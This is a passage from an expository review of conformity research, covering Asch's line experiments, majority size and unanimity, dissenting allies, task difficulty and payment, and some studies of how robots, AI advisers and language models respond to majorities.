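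Deutsch and Gerard found that yielding could carry over from one task to another. The 48 people who started with the memory series averaged 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for the 51 who started with the lines in view. People who had given in when they were less sure went on giving in when they could see the lines. The majority was still present, so this does not show that conformity outlasts the group. It does suggest that commitment can reduce independence as well as strengthen it, since people may stick to a habit of agreeing just as they stick to an answer they have written down.

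### Whose majority it is

People's response to a majority also depends on who is in it. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) reported a British experiment in which psychology students conformed more to supposed fellow psychology students than to students of another subject. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used a similar design with language models and reported a conformity rate of 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group one.

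Soffer and colleagues compare both figures with a neutral rate of 32%. Asch's first report gives the same rate, and Bond and Smith's description of the experiment mentions no neutral condition, so the 32% may not come from this experiment. Comparing the two majorities with each other is therefore safer. The difference in rates is very large for a single experiment, and much larger than the average difference that Bond and Smith found across American studies.

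Psychology students do not have better eyesight than other students, so if people used the majority only as evidence of a line's length, both majorities should have been about equally persuasive. The gap therefore seems to be evidence of normative influence, because people usually care more about what their own group thinks of them. They may even disagree with an out-group to show that they are different from it.

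But people also tend to trust members of their own group more. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged in a footnote that experience often teaches people that fellow members are reliable and mean well. They did not expect group membership to affect trust among strangers who were all plainly able to see the lines and trying to answer correctly. Abrams and colleagues disagreed, as their title implies. They thought that belonging to a group helps people decide what is true, as well as giving them someone to please.

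### Robots, AI advisers and language models

Deutsch and Gerard described a case in which approval would hardly matter. Suppose someone judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he has always found reliable gives a different answer. He might well change his mind because he trusts the instrument's accuracy. Experimenters can create a similar situation with a majority made up of robots, since robots have little power to reject anyone.

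On easy questions, adults seem to follow robots less than they follow people. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes several experiments on this. Brandstetter and colleagues asked people to judge lines and give the past tense of verbs alongside either other people or small humanoid robots. Participants conformed to the people but not to the robots, and they conformed more on ambiguous items. Vollmer and colleagues also found that adults followed a human majority but not a robot one when judging lines, although children aged seven to nine did follow the robots.

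These results fit the idea that adults yield on easy questions because they care what other people think of them. They would also make sense if adults doubted that a robot could judge lines properly and so treated its answer as poor evidence. Some adults did conform to robots, however. Elson and colleagues showed 119 volunteers a simulated video call with seven robots, and 52% did not conform, compared with 26% in Asch's first report. Conformity fell in the second half of the session, which might mean that people came to trust the robots' eyesight less.

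When a question is hard or has no clear answer, robots have more influence. In a study by Salomons and colleagues using the card game Dixit, where no answer was objectively right, participants often adopted the answers of three robots that had chosen first. Participants stopped once the robots had lost credibility, as one would expect if they had been treating the robots as a source of information. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) summarise the wider research as showing that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but that robots' informational influence grows on uncertain tasks such as judging emotions.

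Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Mind in the Machine*, cite earlier work in which people conformed more on harder tasks, but whether the answers came from a computer, a robot or a person made no consistent difference. Their own experiment adds little, because it used a single toy robot to advise 49 students, and the effects that were statistically significant changed when the analysis accounted for what the students had expected of the robot.

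Tsuchiya and Baba tested AI advisers on difficult tasks, which they chose so that people working without advice would be right 60–70% of the time. Their 348 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Each participant made a prediction, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AI systems, and made a final prediction. Each system was right in 70% of the cases.

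When the systems largely agreed with one another, people relied on them too much. Giving three systems a more human-like manner made them seem more useful in some tasks, but on average did not increase the pressure to conform. This fits informational influence better than a wish to be accepted. The situation differed from Asch's, however, because the advisers were often right and the participants had good reason to be unsure. There was also no panel of human advisers for comparison.

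Recent studies have put language models in the lone subject's place. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple, after assigning each model a preference and telling it that others preferred the opposite. Four models switched more often when votes were named than when they were anonymous, and five switched more often when told that the others had seen the room. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, twelve models answered factual questions after seeing peers unanimously give a wrong answer. The average conformity rate was 13.3% with unlabelled peers, 16.7% with an in-group majority and 7.6% with an out-group majority. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, giving each a clue of its own and the choices of advisers who were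 as reliable as the clue. When the clue and each adviser were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' choices more than one and a half times the correct weight under probability theory, and gave their own clue too little.

These experiments show which details of a situation change a model's answers, and researchers can vary those details far more easily than with people. But the experiments can't show why people conform, because models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of conformity, and may be imitating the human pattern. The models also varied a great deal. In Soffer and colleagues' study, one small model conformed 41% of the time with unlabelled peers, while none of the others exceeded 17%. The result from the named ballots may be the most useful for psychologists. Several models conformed more when others could see their votes, although nobody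 has established that a language model wants to be accepted. A difference between public and private answers is therefore weak evidence of a desire for acceptance unless other evidence supports it.

### Whether the motives can be separated

Some psychologists doubt that any experiment could separate the two motives cleanly, partly because each can produce the other. Asch's subjects usually began by wondering why the answers differed. As the disagreement continued, many started to suspect a fault in their eyes or judgement, and then feared that the others would notice it and think them foolish. An experimenter who made such a man more confident of his eyesight would reduce both his reliance on the others and his fear of them. Wanting to agree with the group can also create doubt, as when a man tried to see the lines as the others did and ended up confused.

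Privacy is also an imperfect test of normative influence. One of Asch's subjects, who had made ten errors, mentioned that he had recently marked Thomas Dewey on a student ballot for president although he preferred Harry Truman. He could have voted as he liked, but he thought that Dewey would win and that most people wanted him. Deutsch and Gerard's definition allows for such cases. It counts a person's expectations of himself as a source of normative influence, so under that definition anonymity could not remove the influence completely.

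Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, objects to Deutsch and Gerard's scheme for a different reason. He accepts that people sometimes go along with others to gain approval, but thinks the scheme treats the group as an outside force that can reward or punish a person, so that influence specifically from a group looks like mere compliance. The scheme attributes real changes of mind to informational influence, which it assumes works the same whether or not the source belongs to one's own group.

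The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues proposed an alternative, self-categorization theory. In this theory, people sort themselves and others into categories, such as psychology students or Britons, and expect to agree with members of their own category about things they can all observe. When those members disagree with them, people become uncertain, look to the group for a valid answer, and may sincerely accept the group's answer.

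On this view, strangers can unsettle the subject in the line experiment because he sees them as fellow humans with eyes like his own. Spears even imagines someone in an unfamiliar forest who runs because a rabbit has bolted, since a tiger could prey on either of them.

Self-categorization theory readily explains why people are swayed more by students of their own subject than by students of another, even when both groups can judge the lines equally well. It could also explain why adults pay less attention to robots. But a person belongs to many categories, from a university course to the human species, and a researcher who chooses the relevant one after seeing the results can explain almost any result. The theory is easier to test when the experimenter decides in advance which category to emphasise, as Abrams and colleagues did.

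Part of the disagreement is only about terms. If someone trusts his colleagues because they have often been right before, Deutsch and Gerard would call their influence informational, and Spears could call it group influence. The two accounts make different predictions when in-group members know no more than anyone else, as with the lines. Deutsch and Gerard's reasoning implies that an in-group of strangers should have no more influence than other strangers once approval no longer matters. Self-categorization theory implies that people should still find their own group more convincing, even when they answer in private and will never see the others again.

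## How many people, and whether they all agree

Asch also tested whether the size of a majority or its unanimity mattered more, and his results pointed to unanimity. Conformity stopped rising at about three opponents, so eight swayed people about as much as three did. If one member of the group disagreed with the rest of the majority, most of the conformity could disappear.

### From one opponent to fifteen

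In one series of experiments, Asch varied the number of confederates from one to 15. The error rates on critical trials were:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Subjects who faced a single opponent nearly always reported what they saw. A second opponent noticeably increased errors, and a third more than doubled the error rate. Adding more opponents made no clear difference.

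Asch's first report, from 1951, had similar figures. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, quotes error rates of 2.8%, 12.8% and 33.3% for one, two and three opponents. The range of scores changed even more than the average. Nobody erred more than once in 12 critical trials against one opponent, or more than five times against two, but some people erred on all 12 against three. People who yielded nearly every time, who made many of the errors in Asch's main experiment, appeared only with three opponents.

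Asch's reports give different numbers of confederates. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that the 1951 report gives the size of the majority in the main experiment as seven on one page and eight on another, while later reports give six to eight, or seven to nine with a few groups of five or six. Some of these differences may come from whether Asch counted the lone subject. The 1956 monograph first gives seven to nine as the size of the whole group, including the subject, and then as the size of the majority alone.

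A more serious problem with the series on majority size is that the published accounts are inconsistent about the sizes. In 1951 Asch listed majorities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16, but the reprint a year later gave "10–15" instead of 16. The 1955 article has no result for a majority of eight, although 50 people faced one in the 1951 report, more than for any other size. Bond suggests that the practical difficulties of staging the experiment may explain the discrepancies. Uncertainty about the sizes makes it hard to fit a precise curve to the results.

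The groups were also small. Bond counts 144 participants in the 1951 series, which leaves at most 94 for the other five sizes, an average of fewer than 20 each. If their scores varied as much as those in the main experiment, each group's average had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Asch's series therefore can't show whether nine opponents are slightly more persuasive than four. The jump from one opponent to three is more certain, because scores hardly varied among the people who faced only one.

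Asch thought that the size of the majority stopped mattering after three because three people already looked like a fair sample of everyone. The subject had no reason to expect that other people would side with him, so the majority was "symbolic of what any portion of humanity might perceive", and a fourth or fifth person only confirmed that impression.

Subjects may also have doubted that each answer was a separate judgement. Many of those who yielded suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first man to speak, which would make seven answers little better as evidence than one. In 1977 David Wilder found that people had less influence when he described them as a discussion group than when he described them as separate individuals, even though they had formed their opinions before any discussion. But such doubts can't fully explain how Asch's subjects behaved, because those who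 suspected the others of copying still followed them, whereas a single opponent persuaded almost nobody.

### Formulas for the effect of numbers

Psychologists have proposed several formulas for how influence grows with the number of people. In each, I is influence, here the error rate on critical trials, and N is the number of people who disagree with the lone subject.

Bibb Latané's social impact theory, published in 1981, has the simplest formula:

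I = s × N^t

The constant s equals the influence of one person. The exponent t is less than one, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.46, doubling the number of people multiplies their influence by 2^0.46, or about 1.4.

In 1984 Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod objected that under this formula the first person always has the largest effect, whereas Asch had found that the second and third added more. They also thought it implausible that influence could grow without limit. Their social influence model gives an S-shaped curve:

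I = c × exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175))

Exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and c is the highest level influence can reach. When N is zero, the inner exponential equals 1 and the formula gives c × exp(−4), about 2% of c. As N grows, the inner exponential shrinks towards zero and I approaches c. The 4 determines how low the curve starts, and the exponent 1.175 determines how fast it climbs. Bond prints this exponent as 1.75 where he introduces the model and as 1.175 in his graph. He says in a note that 1.75 may be a misprint, since 1.175 reproduces Tanford and Penrod's results better.

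Brian Mullen's formula, from 1983, uses the other-total ratio, which is the number of people in the opposing group divided by the number in the whole group:

I = a × N ÷ (N + 1)

The constant a varies with the task, and the 1 stands for the lone subject. The ratio is 1/2 with one opponent, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Mullen reasoned that people who are more heavily outnumbered become more conscious of themselves, and so try harder to match the group's standard. Garold Stasser and James Davis had already used the same ratio in 1981 for a different reason. They proposed squaring it when people want acceptance as well as accuracy, because a person must take in the majority's view and then yield to it, and each step depends on the ratio.

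Bond drew all four curves on one graph, with constants that make them give similar values for three opponents. He used s = 20 and t = 0.46 for social impact theory, c = 0.33 for the S-shaped curve, a = 0.44 for the other-total ratio and a = 0.59 for its square. Working them out gives these error rates:

| Opponents | Social impact theory | S-shaped model | Other-total ratio | Ratio squared | Asch (1955) |
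|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 7.6% | 22.0% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 21.7% | 29.3% | 26.2% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| 8 | 52.1% | 33.0% | 39.1% | 46.6% | 37.1% for seven, 35.1% for nine |

The S-shaped model comes closest to Asch's results for one and two opponents, though it still overestimates both. With an exponent of 1.75, it would fit much worse, predicting 28.7% for two opponents. Social impact theory is furthest off for large groups. With these constants, it predicts an error rate of nearly 70% for 15 opponents, about twice what Asch found, and more than 100% for 34. But Tanford and Penrod had used Asch's results to argue for an S-shape, so the better fit is not an independent test of their model.

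Jennifer Campbell and Patricia Fairey argued in 1989 that the effect of adding people to the majority should depend on why people conform. Someone looking for information learns most from the first person, because later ones mostly repeat the first. Someone worried about disapproval may not mind disagreeing with one person, which is common, but may find it uncomfortable to disagree with three. They tested this with 210 students who estimated numbers of dots. When the students had little chance to study the dots and the others' answers were only moderately wrong, the first person made the most difference. When the students could look carefully and the others' answers were very wrong, going from one person to three made more difference. Asch's lines were easy to see, so his results fit the second pattern.

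### What 125 experiments showed

Bond found only 16 studies that directly varied the size of a unanimous majority, and their results conflict. In some, conformity rose steadily as the majority grew. In others, it rose and then levelled off, or did not change. In a 1961 experiment by L. A. Rosenberg, conformity was lower with four opponents than with three.

The best-known evidence against Asch's conclusion is a 1968 study by Harold Gerard, Deutsch's co-author in 1955, and two colleagues. They tested 154 students in booths with two to seven supposed opponents, and conformity rose steadily with the number of opponents. However, men faced only even numbers of opponents and women only odd numbers. Any difference between neighbouring group sizes may therefore partly reflect a difference between men and women, and women conformed somewhat more in American experiments.

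Bond got round the shortage by comparing experiments that had used majorities of different sizes, whatever they were designed to test. He took 125 experiments with Asch's line task, mostly the same ones that he and Smith had analysed in 1996. He adjusted the effect sizes for differences in gender, date, culture and several features of the procedure. He then looked separately at face-to-face experiments and experiments in booths, and at public answers, which the others would learn, and private ones. For majorities of two or more, he found:

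| Setting | Experiments | Change in effect size (d) per extra opponent | Variation explained by majority size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, public answers | 79 | +0.06 | 9% |
| Booths, public answers | 28 | +0.03 | 1% |
| Booths, private answers | 10 | +0.09 | 26% |
| Face to face, private answers | 4 | −0.14 | 99% |

When answers were public, the size of the majority made little difference. Adding ten people to a face-to-face majority would raise the effect by just over half a standard deviation, if the trend continued that far. Most of this upward trend comes from one experiment with two opponents, where the effect was 0.44, and 18 experiments with eight, where it averaged 1.19. In between, the average effect was 0.86 with three opponents, 0.68 with four, 1.12 with five, 0.58 with six and 0.95 with seven. Bond calls these averages very similar. They vary more than that suggests, but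 they show no trend. These results give some support to Asch's view that three people are enough to produce the full effect.

The steeper rise for private answers in booths suggests informational influence, since a person who answers privately has less reason to fear the others, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from one study. Five of the ten experiments used three opponents, and the other five used two, four, five, six and seven respectively. Those other five must all come from the 1968 study by Gerard and his colleagues, because Bond included it and treated each of its majority sizes as a separate experiment. His analysis is therefore not an independent check on their result, although he did adjust for gender.

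The fall for private answers given face to face is even less certain because it comes from only four experiments, two with three opponents, one with eight and one with nine. The 99% in the table only means that these few results happen to lie close to a straight line. Bond had not expected the fall and thought participants' suspicion might explain it, since eight people agreeing on an obvious mistake is more surprising than three doing so. People may also resent strong pressure and resist it when they can answer privately. If suspicion does grow with the size of the majority, it could hide a real increase in the majority's influence, including in Asch's own results.

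Earlier reviews had favoured curved formulas over a straight line, but Bond found that this depended on including people who faced one opponent or none. Any graph that includes people judging alone has to start near zero, climb quickly and then flatten, which a straight line can't fit. From two opponents upwards, the curves are all fairly flat, and differences between experiments obscure the remaining curvature. Among face-to-face experiments with public answers, a straight line explained 9% of the variation, social impact theory 8%, the other-total ratio 6% and the S-shaped model 2%.

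Including the experiments with one opponent improved the curves' fit relative to the straight line's. Only one such experiment used private answers in booths, yet adding it raised the share of variation explained by the other-total ratio from 30% to 53%, and by the straight line from 26% to 42%. A good fit over the whole range therefore shows mainly that a group has more influence than nobody, and little about what happens when a group of four grows to eight. Bond also could not test Asch's jump between two and three opponents very well, because only five of the 125 experiments used two.

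The only result for a majority larger than nine in the line experiment is Asch's own, and he variously reported that group's size as 10–15, 15 or 16. Once he had concluded that three confederates were enough, other researchers had little reason to recruit and rehearse a dozen. Three was the most common majority size in the experiments Bond collected, and nearly two thirds of them used four or fewer. A few studies of opinions used majorities of up to 12, but participants only read what those people had supposedly said. In the largest of these studies, with 1,008 students, influence kept rising as the majority grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

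More recent experiments have often found that larger groups have more influence. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* found that three confederates distorted 21 people's public answers about a quarter more than two did. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, list several experiments in which people were more likely to adopt an answer if more people had given it. Even three- and four-year-olds were more likely to change their minds about an ambiguous object when three people disagreed with them than when one did.

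Mercier and Morin also explain why some experiments find that adding people makes no difference. If a task is so hard that most participants adopt the first person's answer, additional people have hardly anyone left to persuade. This happened in Campbell and Fairey's experiment when participants could barely see the dots. Adding people also makes no difference if participants are so sure of themselves that they ignore everyone. An experiment may therefore find no effect because its task was badly chosen.

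### An ally

Asch tested the effect of unanimity by giving the subject an ally who answered correctly while the rest of the group gave the wrong answer. The ally was either another real participant or a confederate told to answer correctly. With an ally, subjects made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Chiodo quotes a lower error rate of 5.5% from the 1951 report, about a sixth of the usual rate. The two reports may describe different kinds of ally.

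The ally's effect can't be due to the majority having one fewer member, because subjects who faced six opponents erred about as often as those who faced seven. Mullen's ratio, which can describe any split, doesn't explain the effect either. In a group of eight, replacing one of seven opponents with an ally lowers the ratio only from 7/8 to 6/8. With Bond's constant, the predicted error rate falls from 38.5% to 33%, much less than it fell in Asch's experiment. A theory that explains the ally's effect has to include some influence from the ally himself.

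According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, Asch's subjects disagreed with the majority about two thirds of the time when it was unanimous, and about 95% of the time when it was above 80% but not unanimous.

Subjects usually felt warmly towards the ally and said he inspired confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent. The error rates suggest they were mistaken. Their denials are another reason to be cautious about what people say in interviews about their own conformity.

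An ally who gives the right answer could help the subject in several ways. He gives the subject better evidence, keeps him from being alone in disagreeing, and shows that a person can disagree without anything bad happening. Asch's next experiments separated some of these possibilities by having the dissenter give a wrong answer too.

### Dissenters who are also wrong

In one version, the majority chose the line furthest from the right length and the dissenter chose the other wrong line, which was closer. Subjects' errors fell by about a third, and no subject yielded to the majority nearly all the time. In another version, the majority chose the closer wrong line and the dissenter chose the one furthest off. Errors fell to 9%.

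A dissenter can help without confirming the right answer. Neither of these dissenters ever gave it, yet the more extreme one, whose answers were the least accurate in the group, reduced participants' errors almost as much as a truthful ally.

Asch's figures suggest that moderate and extreme dissenters both greatly reduced conformity to the majority, although subjects made more errors with the moderate one. Most of those errors were moderate too, so they matched the dissenter's answer and not the majority's. If total errors fell by a third from about 37%, they came to roughly 25%, and fewer than half of those matched the majority. The conformity rate was therefore at most about 12%, close to the 9% with the extreme dissenter, when all the errors matched the majority. The moderate dissenter also attracted some followers, perhaps because his answer offered a compromise.

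Vernon Allen and John Levine went further in 1971 and found that even an ally who was plainly a poor judge of lines reduced conformity. He wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines very well. Asch had kept people with visibly poor eyesight out of his majorities, presumably so that subjects would take the majority's answers seriously.

A man who can't see the lines provides little evidence about their length, so the result counts against the idea that an ally helps only as a reliable witness. It suggests that people find it easier to disagree when someone else already has, which fits normative influence. The result doesn't show that an ally's eyesight makes no difference. It also doesn't rule out informational influence, since a subject who kept hearing the half-blind man give the right answer might conclude that he could see better than he claimed.

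The effect of wrong dissenters could also arise because subjects treat other people's answers as evidence. A subject who hears seven identical answers may think that seven people can't all be mistaken. Once one of them gives a different answer, someone in the room must be wrong about a simple line, and the subject may find it easier to believe that the others are too. Asch's own explanation, that the majority seems to speak for everyone, would also predict that any dissent weakens conformity.

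### Losing an ally, and gaining one

In one of Asch's experiments, the ally answered correctly for the first six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects made no errors. After the switch, errors rose at once to about the rate found when the majority was unanimous throughout. Chiodo quotes an error rate of 28.5% after the switch.

This surprised Asch, who had expected that resisting the majority with a partner would give subjects some lasting strength. He suspected that the ally's switch to the majority had itself caused some of the errors, so he had the ally leave the room instead. To avoid suspicion, the experimenter said beforehand that the ally had an appointment with the dean. Errors still rose after the ally left, but less than when he changed sides.

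An ally's support can last a little after he leaves, but not if he appears to change his mind. Unlike an ally who only leaves, one who joins the majority adds another opponent and gives the subject a new reason to doubt the answers they had agreed on. Asch's comparison can't separate these two effects, but one more opponent made little difference in his experiments on majority size, so the change of mind probably matters more.

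In another variation, the ally began giving correct answers only halfway through. Chiodo reports an error rate of 8.7% with his support, and takes the difference from the 5.5% with an ally throughout as a sign that conformity persists. With groups as small as Asch's, a gap of about three percentage points could easily be chance. The large fall from the usual error rate matters more, because it means that people who had been yielding could stop.

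These changes help answer whether individuals in Asch's main experiment were so consistent because they felt bound to continue as they had begun. If they were, subjects who had resisted with an ally should have kept resisting after he deserted, and those who had yielded should have kept yielding after a late ally arrived. Most changed with the situation instead. Commitment may still have some effect, as it did when Deutsch and Gerard had people write their answers down, but it can't explain most of the consistency.

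### How complete the agreement must be

In another of Asch's experiments, everyone began by answering correctly, and the confederates gradually switched to the wrong answer until the subject was alone by the sixth trial. As long as even one person still agreed with him, the subject almost always remained independent, but his errors rose abruptly when the last supporter left.

Other experiments have found a more gradual change. Mercier and Morin describe a series by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, who varied the share of people agreeing on an answer from 50% to 100% in tasks where participants were trying to be accurate. Participants were more likely to adopt the majority's answer when the share was larger. The difference from Asch's result makes sense if unanimity matters most when people fear standing out. Someone looking for information still learns something from a majority of 80%, and more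 from one of 90%.

Researchers disagree about the shape of this gradual rise. Suppose that 70% of a group chooses one of two options. Some students of cultural evolution expect a newcomer to choose it more than 70% of the time, so that popular choices become more popular still. Social impact theorists expect the newcomer to choose it somewhat less often than that, because they think small minorities have more influence than their numbers would suggest. Mercier and Morin found no decisive evidence for either view over the simpler view that influence rises steadily with the majority's share.

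## Why uncertainty makes people defer

A person who is unsure of an answer has more to learn from other people than one who is sure. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and several people have just answered B. Two listeners both think this group would be 20 times as likely to say B if B were right as if A were right. The first listener began 60% sure of A, and the second 99.9% sure. By the rules of probability, the first should now think A only about 7% likely, while the second should still think it about 98% likely. Both judged the evidence equally strong, so their conclusions differ only because of how sure they were beforehand.

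Informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, ought to be weak for Asch's lines and strong for hard questions. Uncertainty may also strengthen normative influence, because people may be more willing to give way to please others when their own answer could easily be wrong.

### A light that did not move

Muzafer Sherif's 1935 experiments used an extremely uncertain task. People in a dark room judged how far a still point of light appeared to move, with nothing else visible to measure the movement against. People who judged alone gradually settled on a range of their own, which differed from person to person. When Sherif brought people together, their estimates converged. People who had started in a group mostly kept to the group's range when they later judged alone, which suggests that they had accepted it privately.

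No confederate was pushing a wrong answer, so people seem to have converged because they used one another's estimates as evidence. They may have been learning, in part, what size of number was reasonable. Someone who has no idea whether to say two inches or twenty can learn this from the others without believing that the others see the light any better.

Textbooks, including one from Macmillan, contrast Sherif's ambiguous question with Asch's clear one. The contrast is useful for teaching, but it can't measure the effect of uncertainty because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Sherif's participants estimated a distance and heard varied, sincere estimates from others, while Asch's chose among three lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. A proper test would make the question harder and keep everything else the same.

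### Harder lines and harder questions

Asch is often said to have run this test himself. According to *Task Difficulty*, a page of study notes from tutor2u, he made the lines harder to tell apart, and conformity rose because subjects were more likely to think the confederates were right. His main experiment gives only weak support for this account. Subjects yielded about as often to the nearer wrong line as to the further one, but both were easy to rule out, so the experiment compared very easy questions with slightly easier ones. Asch later widened the gap to seven inches, which made the question even easier.

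One detail of Asch's results points the other way. Subjects made more errors when the standard line was longer, and the smallest difference in length that people can notice grows roughly in proportion to the length. With the 3-inch standard, the wrong lines were off by 25% and 42%. With the 8-inch standard, they were off by only 16% and 22%. The longer lines may therefore have been a little harder to judge, though Asch used only three sets of lines, and the sets differed in other ways too.

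Later researchers used tasks that varied more in difficulty. In 1958 Coleman, Blake and Mouton reported that people gave way to a group more often on harder questions. Deutsch and Gerard's participants also made slightly more errors when they judged the lines from memory.

On a hard question, some people would give the majority's wrong answer even when alone, which complicates comparisons like these. If 20% of people choose a particular wrong answer when alone, and 45% choose it after a group has done so, the group accounts for at most 25 percentage points. Researchers can ignore this correction with Asch's lines, but on harder tasks conformity will look stronger than it is unless they also test people alone.

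### Easy and difficult line-ups

The most informative experiment on difficulty also varied how much people cared about the answer. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, gave people eyewitness tasks in a modified version of Asch's procedure. Each participant worked with two confederates, who answered first and, on the critical trials, gave the same wrong answer. In their review of the experiment, Franzen and Mader report 90 participants and two tasks: picking a man out of a line-up and describing male figures.

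Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the line-up task. Participants saw a photograph of one person, followed at once by a photograph of four people that included the same person, perhaps in different clothes. They called out a number from 1 to 4 to identify that person. The easy version showed the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten, while the difficult version cut these times to half a second and one second.

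Baron and colleagues told half the participants that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate participants would win $20. They told the others that this was a pilot study and that their answers did not matter much. Two levels of difficulty and two levels of importance gave four conditions, averaging about 22 people each.

On the easy task, people in the low-importance condition conformed about a third of the time, close to the rate Asch had found. A prize for accuracy cut this by about half, to 15%. On the difficult task, the prize made people follow the confederates more often. In a second study with difficult tasks, Baron and colleagues again found more conformity when the incentive was higher.

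The result on the easy task makes sense if people went along mainly for social reasons. They could see which man was the right one, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing with two strangers until a prize was at stake. On the difficult task, participants had only glimpsed a face, and the two other witnesses agreed with each other. Someone who badly wants to be right will rely on whichever source seems better, and in this case that was often the other witnesses.

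This explanation, which Open Textbooks also gives, accounts for the fall more easily than for the rise. If the confederates seemed more likely to be right, people would be expected to follow them just as often when nothing was at stake. Perhaps participants who didn't care about the answer went with their first hunch and paid little attention to the others. A prize may also make people more anxious about trusting a half-second glimpse. Either would produce the rise, the first by changing how much people attend to the evidence and the second by changing how confident they feel.

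Participants' own mistakes can't easily explain the rise in conformity. Some people in the difficult condition would have picked the same wrong man as the confederates without hearing their answers, but this was true with or without a prize. If the prize made people look harder, they should have made fewer such mistakes. The prize was also supposed to go to the most accurate participants, the top 12% according to Franzen and Mader, and copying the two confederates would not have put anyone ahead of them.

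Franzen and Mader warn that the small sample might explain why the incentive worked in opposite directions. This is a reasonable worry about the first study because chance can easily produce such a pattern with about 22 people in each condition. The second study makes it less likely that the rise in conformity on hard tasks was due to chance. Of the two studies, only the first provides evidence of a fall on easy tasks, but Franzen and Mader's larger experiment also found a fall.

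### Paying people to be right

Other experiments with payment seem to contradict one another because their questions differed in difficulty. In Bern, where most people could see which line was right, payment reduced conformity somewhat. Yuki Fujita and Kazuo Mori found a larger fall in 2017, when they used the filter glasses from Mori's earlier work and compared paying people for their own accuracy with paying the group. According to Franzen and Mader, conformity vanished when people were paid individually, but that result came from only ten people in the minority, some of whom may have noticed the trick.

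The difference between individual and group payment is reminiscent of the high conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's competing teams. People lose money by agreeing with a wrong majority whether they are paid for their own answers or share a prize, but those who share a prize may also feel that disagreeing lets the others down.

Experiments with trivia questions had the opposite result. In 2020, Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson reported two online experiments in *Financial Incentives And Herding*. People answered questions and rated their confidence, then answered again after seeing the most popular answer. They switched to it more often when a correct answer earned money. According to Franzen and Mader, the sample was 391 people and the payments were $0, $1, $2 or $3 for each correct answer.

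In a follow-up study registered in advance, *Task Importance and Herd Behavior*, Bhanot and Williamson (2019) planned to ask about 260 people 60 multiple-choice questions, and to ask the same questions again a week later. The second time, participants would see their earlier answer beside the most popular one. The researchers sorted the questions into 15 levels of difficulty and spread the four payment amounts evenly across them, so that better-paid questions would not also be harder. They designed the study to detect a rise of three percentage points in switching, which they said was in line with their earlier findings, so the effect of money on copying was probably small.

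People in these online experiments never met those whose answers they saw, so they had little reason to fear disapproval. Those who gave the popular answer were also sincere and might well have been right. Conformity that increases with payment under these conditions is good evidence of informational influence, and it fits what Baron and colleagues found on the difficult task.

Difficulty therefore explains why payment made people more independent about lines and less independent about trivia, but it does not explain every result. Franzen and Mader mention two other experiments. In one, by Bazazi and colleagues (2019), individual payment increased conformity on an estimation task. This fits the explanation, though the experiment compared individual payment with payment for the whole group, not with no payment. In the other, by Maria Andersson and colleagues (2014), individual payment reduced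 conformity when people predicted stock prices. This does not fit, because stock prices are notoriously hard to predict. One possible reason is that being unsure leads people to copy others only if the others seem to know more, and people who know they can't predict a share price may doubt that anyone else can.

### Copying more, or copying the majority disproportionately

The claim that uncertainty makes people "conform more" can mean two things. People might copy others more often instead of relying on their own experience, or they might copy just as often but favour the most popular choice more strongly. Psychologists and biologists have used "conformity" for both, and for other things. *Conformity in mate choice*, a review of research on animals and humans, distinguishes simply copying the majority, setting aside one's own knowledge as Asch's subjects did, and being disproportionately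 likely to adopt the most common behaviour.

Researchers who study cultural evolution usually use "conformity" to mean copying the majority disproportionately, which they call conformity bias. *Can Conformity Bias Transcend Domain Specificity Under Social Dilemma Situations?* gives the example of a newcomer who follows a 60% majority with a probability of 80%. A newcomer with no conformity bias, who copied one member of the group at random, would follow the majority with a probability of 60%.

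Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2018), in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive online crowds*, used a formula that separates the two. It describes how a person chooses among three options after seeing how many others chose each of them in the previous round:

probability of choosing option k = σ × (n_k^θ ÷ (n_1^θ + n_2^θ + n_3^θ)) + (1 − σ) × own preference for k

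Here n_k is the number of other people who chose option k, and "own preference" is the probability that the person would choose k from experience alone. The social learning weight, σ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person relies on others. The conformity exponent, θ, measures how strongly the person favours popular options when copying. When θ is 1, the person copies each option in proportion to the number of people who chose it. When θ is above 1, the person copies popular options more often than that. When θ is 0, the numbers have no effect and the social part of the choice is random. When θ is below 0, the person prefers unpopular options.

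Suppose that ten other people have chosen, six of them option A, three option B and one option C. For a person who relies entirely on the others (σ = 1), the formula gives these probabilities:

| Conformity exponent θ | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
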